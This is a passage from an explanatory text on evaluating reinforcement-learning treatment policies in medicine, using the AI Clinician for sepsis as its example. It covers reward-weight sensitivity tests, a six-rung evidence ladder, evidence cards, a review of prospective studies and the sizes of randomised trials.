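Policy X looks best when it is trained and tested with the first weights. Under the last weights, it does worse than the clinicians, while policy Y beats them under every set of weights. The policies don't need retraining for these comparisons because their feature expectations stay the same and only the weights change.

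The 2024 study trained 69,120 models and also applied *policy restriction*, which blocks potentially hazardous actions. Of the 138,240 resulting policies, 17,182 performed well at first, but 44% of those were suboptimal when evaluated with a different reward. A hospital that tested these 44% only under their own reward would have had no reason to reject them.

About 9,600 policies passed, some probably by luck, since there were more than 120 candidates for every admission in the data. The method also varies only the weights on terms already in the reward, so it can't reveal a harm that no term measures. Restricting the actions a policy can take can also miss harms if the designer bases the limits on past practice. The AI Clinician excluded transitions that appeared fewer than five times in the records, which blocked rarely used treatments but still allowed harmful ones that clinicians gave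 often.

### From retrospective results to trials

Zhao arranges the evidence for a treatment policy on a six-rung ladder. The last column shows each rung applied to the AI Clinician as published in 2018.

| Rung | Question | The AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem match the clinical decision? | Survival is a reasonable goal, but treatment has no cost |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Doubtful, because the records don't fully capture severity |
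| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Yes, by one method of estimation |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Tested on other hospitals, but with only one form of reward |
| Prospective study | Does it help in real use? | Not tested |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after deployment? | Not deployed |

Each rung depends on the ones below it, so the high estimate on the third doesn't make up for the doubt on the second. Zhao recommends using at least two kinds of estimate where possible, but warns that they can agree because they share an assumption. In the vasopressor example, any method that relies only on the recorded state would have the same error.

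Zhao also proposes an evidence card for each study. It would list every term of the reward, who chose it, how the policy changes with the weights, which policies the researchers rejected and the highest rung they reached. A reader of the 2018 paper would then have seen "retrospective, tested at other hospitals" next to the claimed benefit.

Few policies reach the fifth rung. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that trained healthcare policies on records. Three tested the policy prospectively on patients, one of them for insulin delivery in diabetes. Two used a simulated environment, and the other 45 relied on past records alone.

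Some of the claimed benefits are large enough to test in a small randomised trial. If the AI Clinician cut hospital mortality from 16.4% to 7.75%, a trial with about 220 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level. For the same chance of detecting a more believable fall of two percentage points, a trial would need about 5,100 patients in each group.

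Before a trial, a hospital can run the policy and record its recommendations without showing them to clinicians. This reveals missing data and strange doses at no risk to patients, but it can't show whether following the advice would help. Once clinicians see the advice, they may accept, change or ignore it, so a trial measures the effect of the policy and its users together. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which uses a model based on the AI Clinician, also makes the point that recommendations matter only if clinicians act on them.

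A trial can still miss what the reward leaves out if it measures only what the reward measures. A trial of a survival-only policy should also count days on organ support and complications from vasopressors. A trial of the narrative reward should count deaths separately, because that reward was less strongly linked to death than the survival-only reward.
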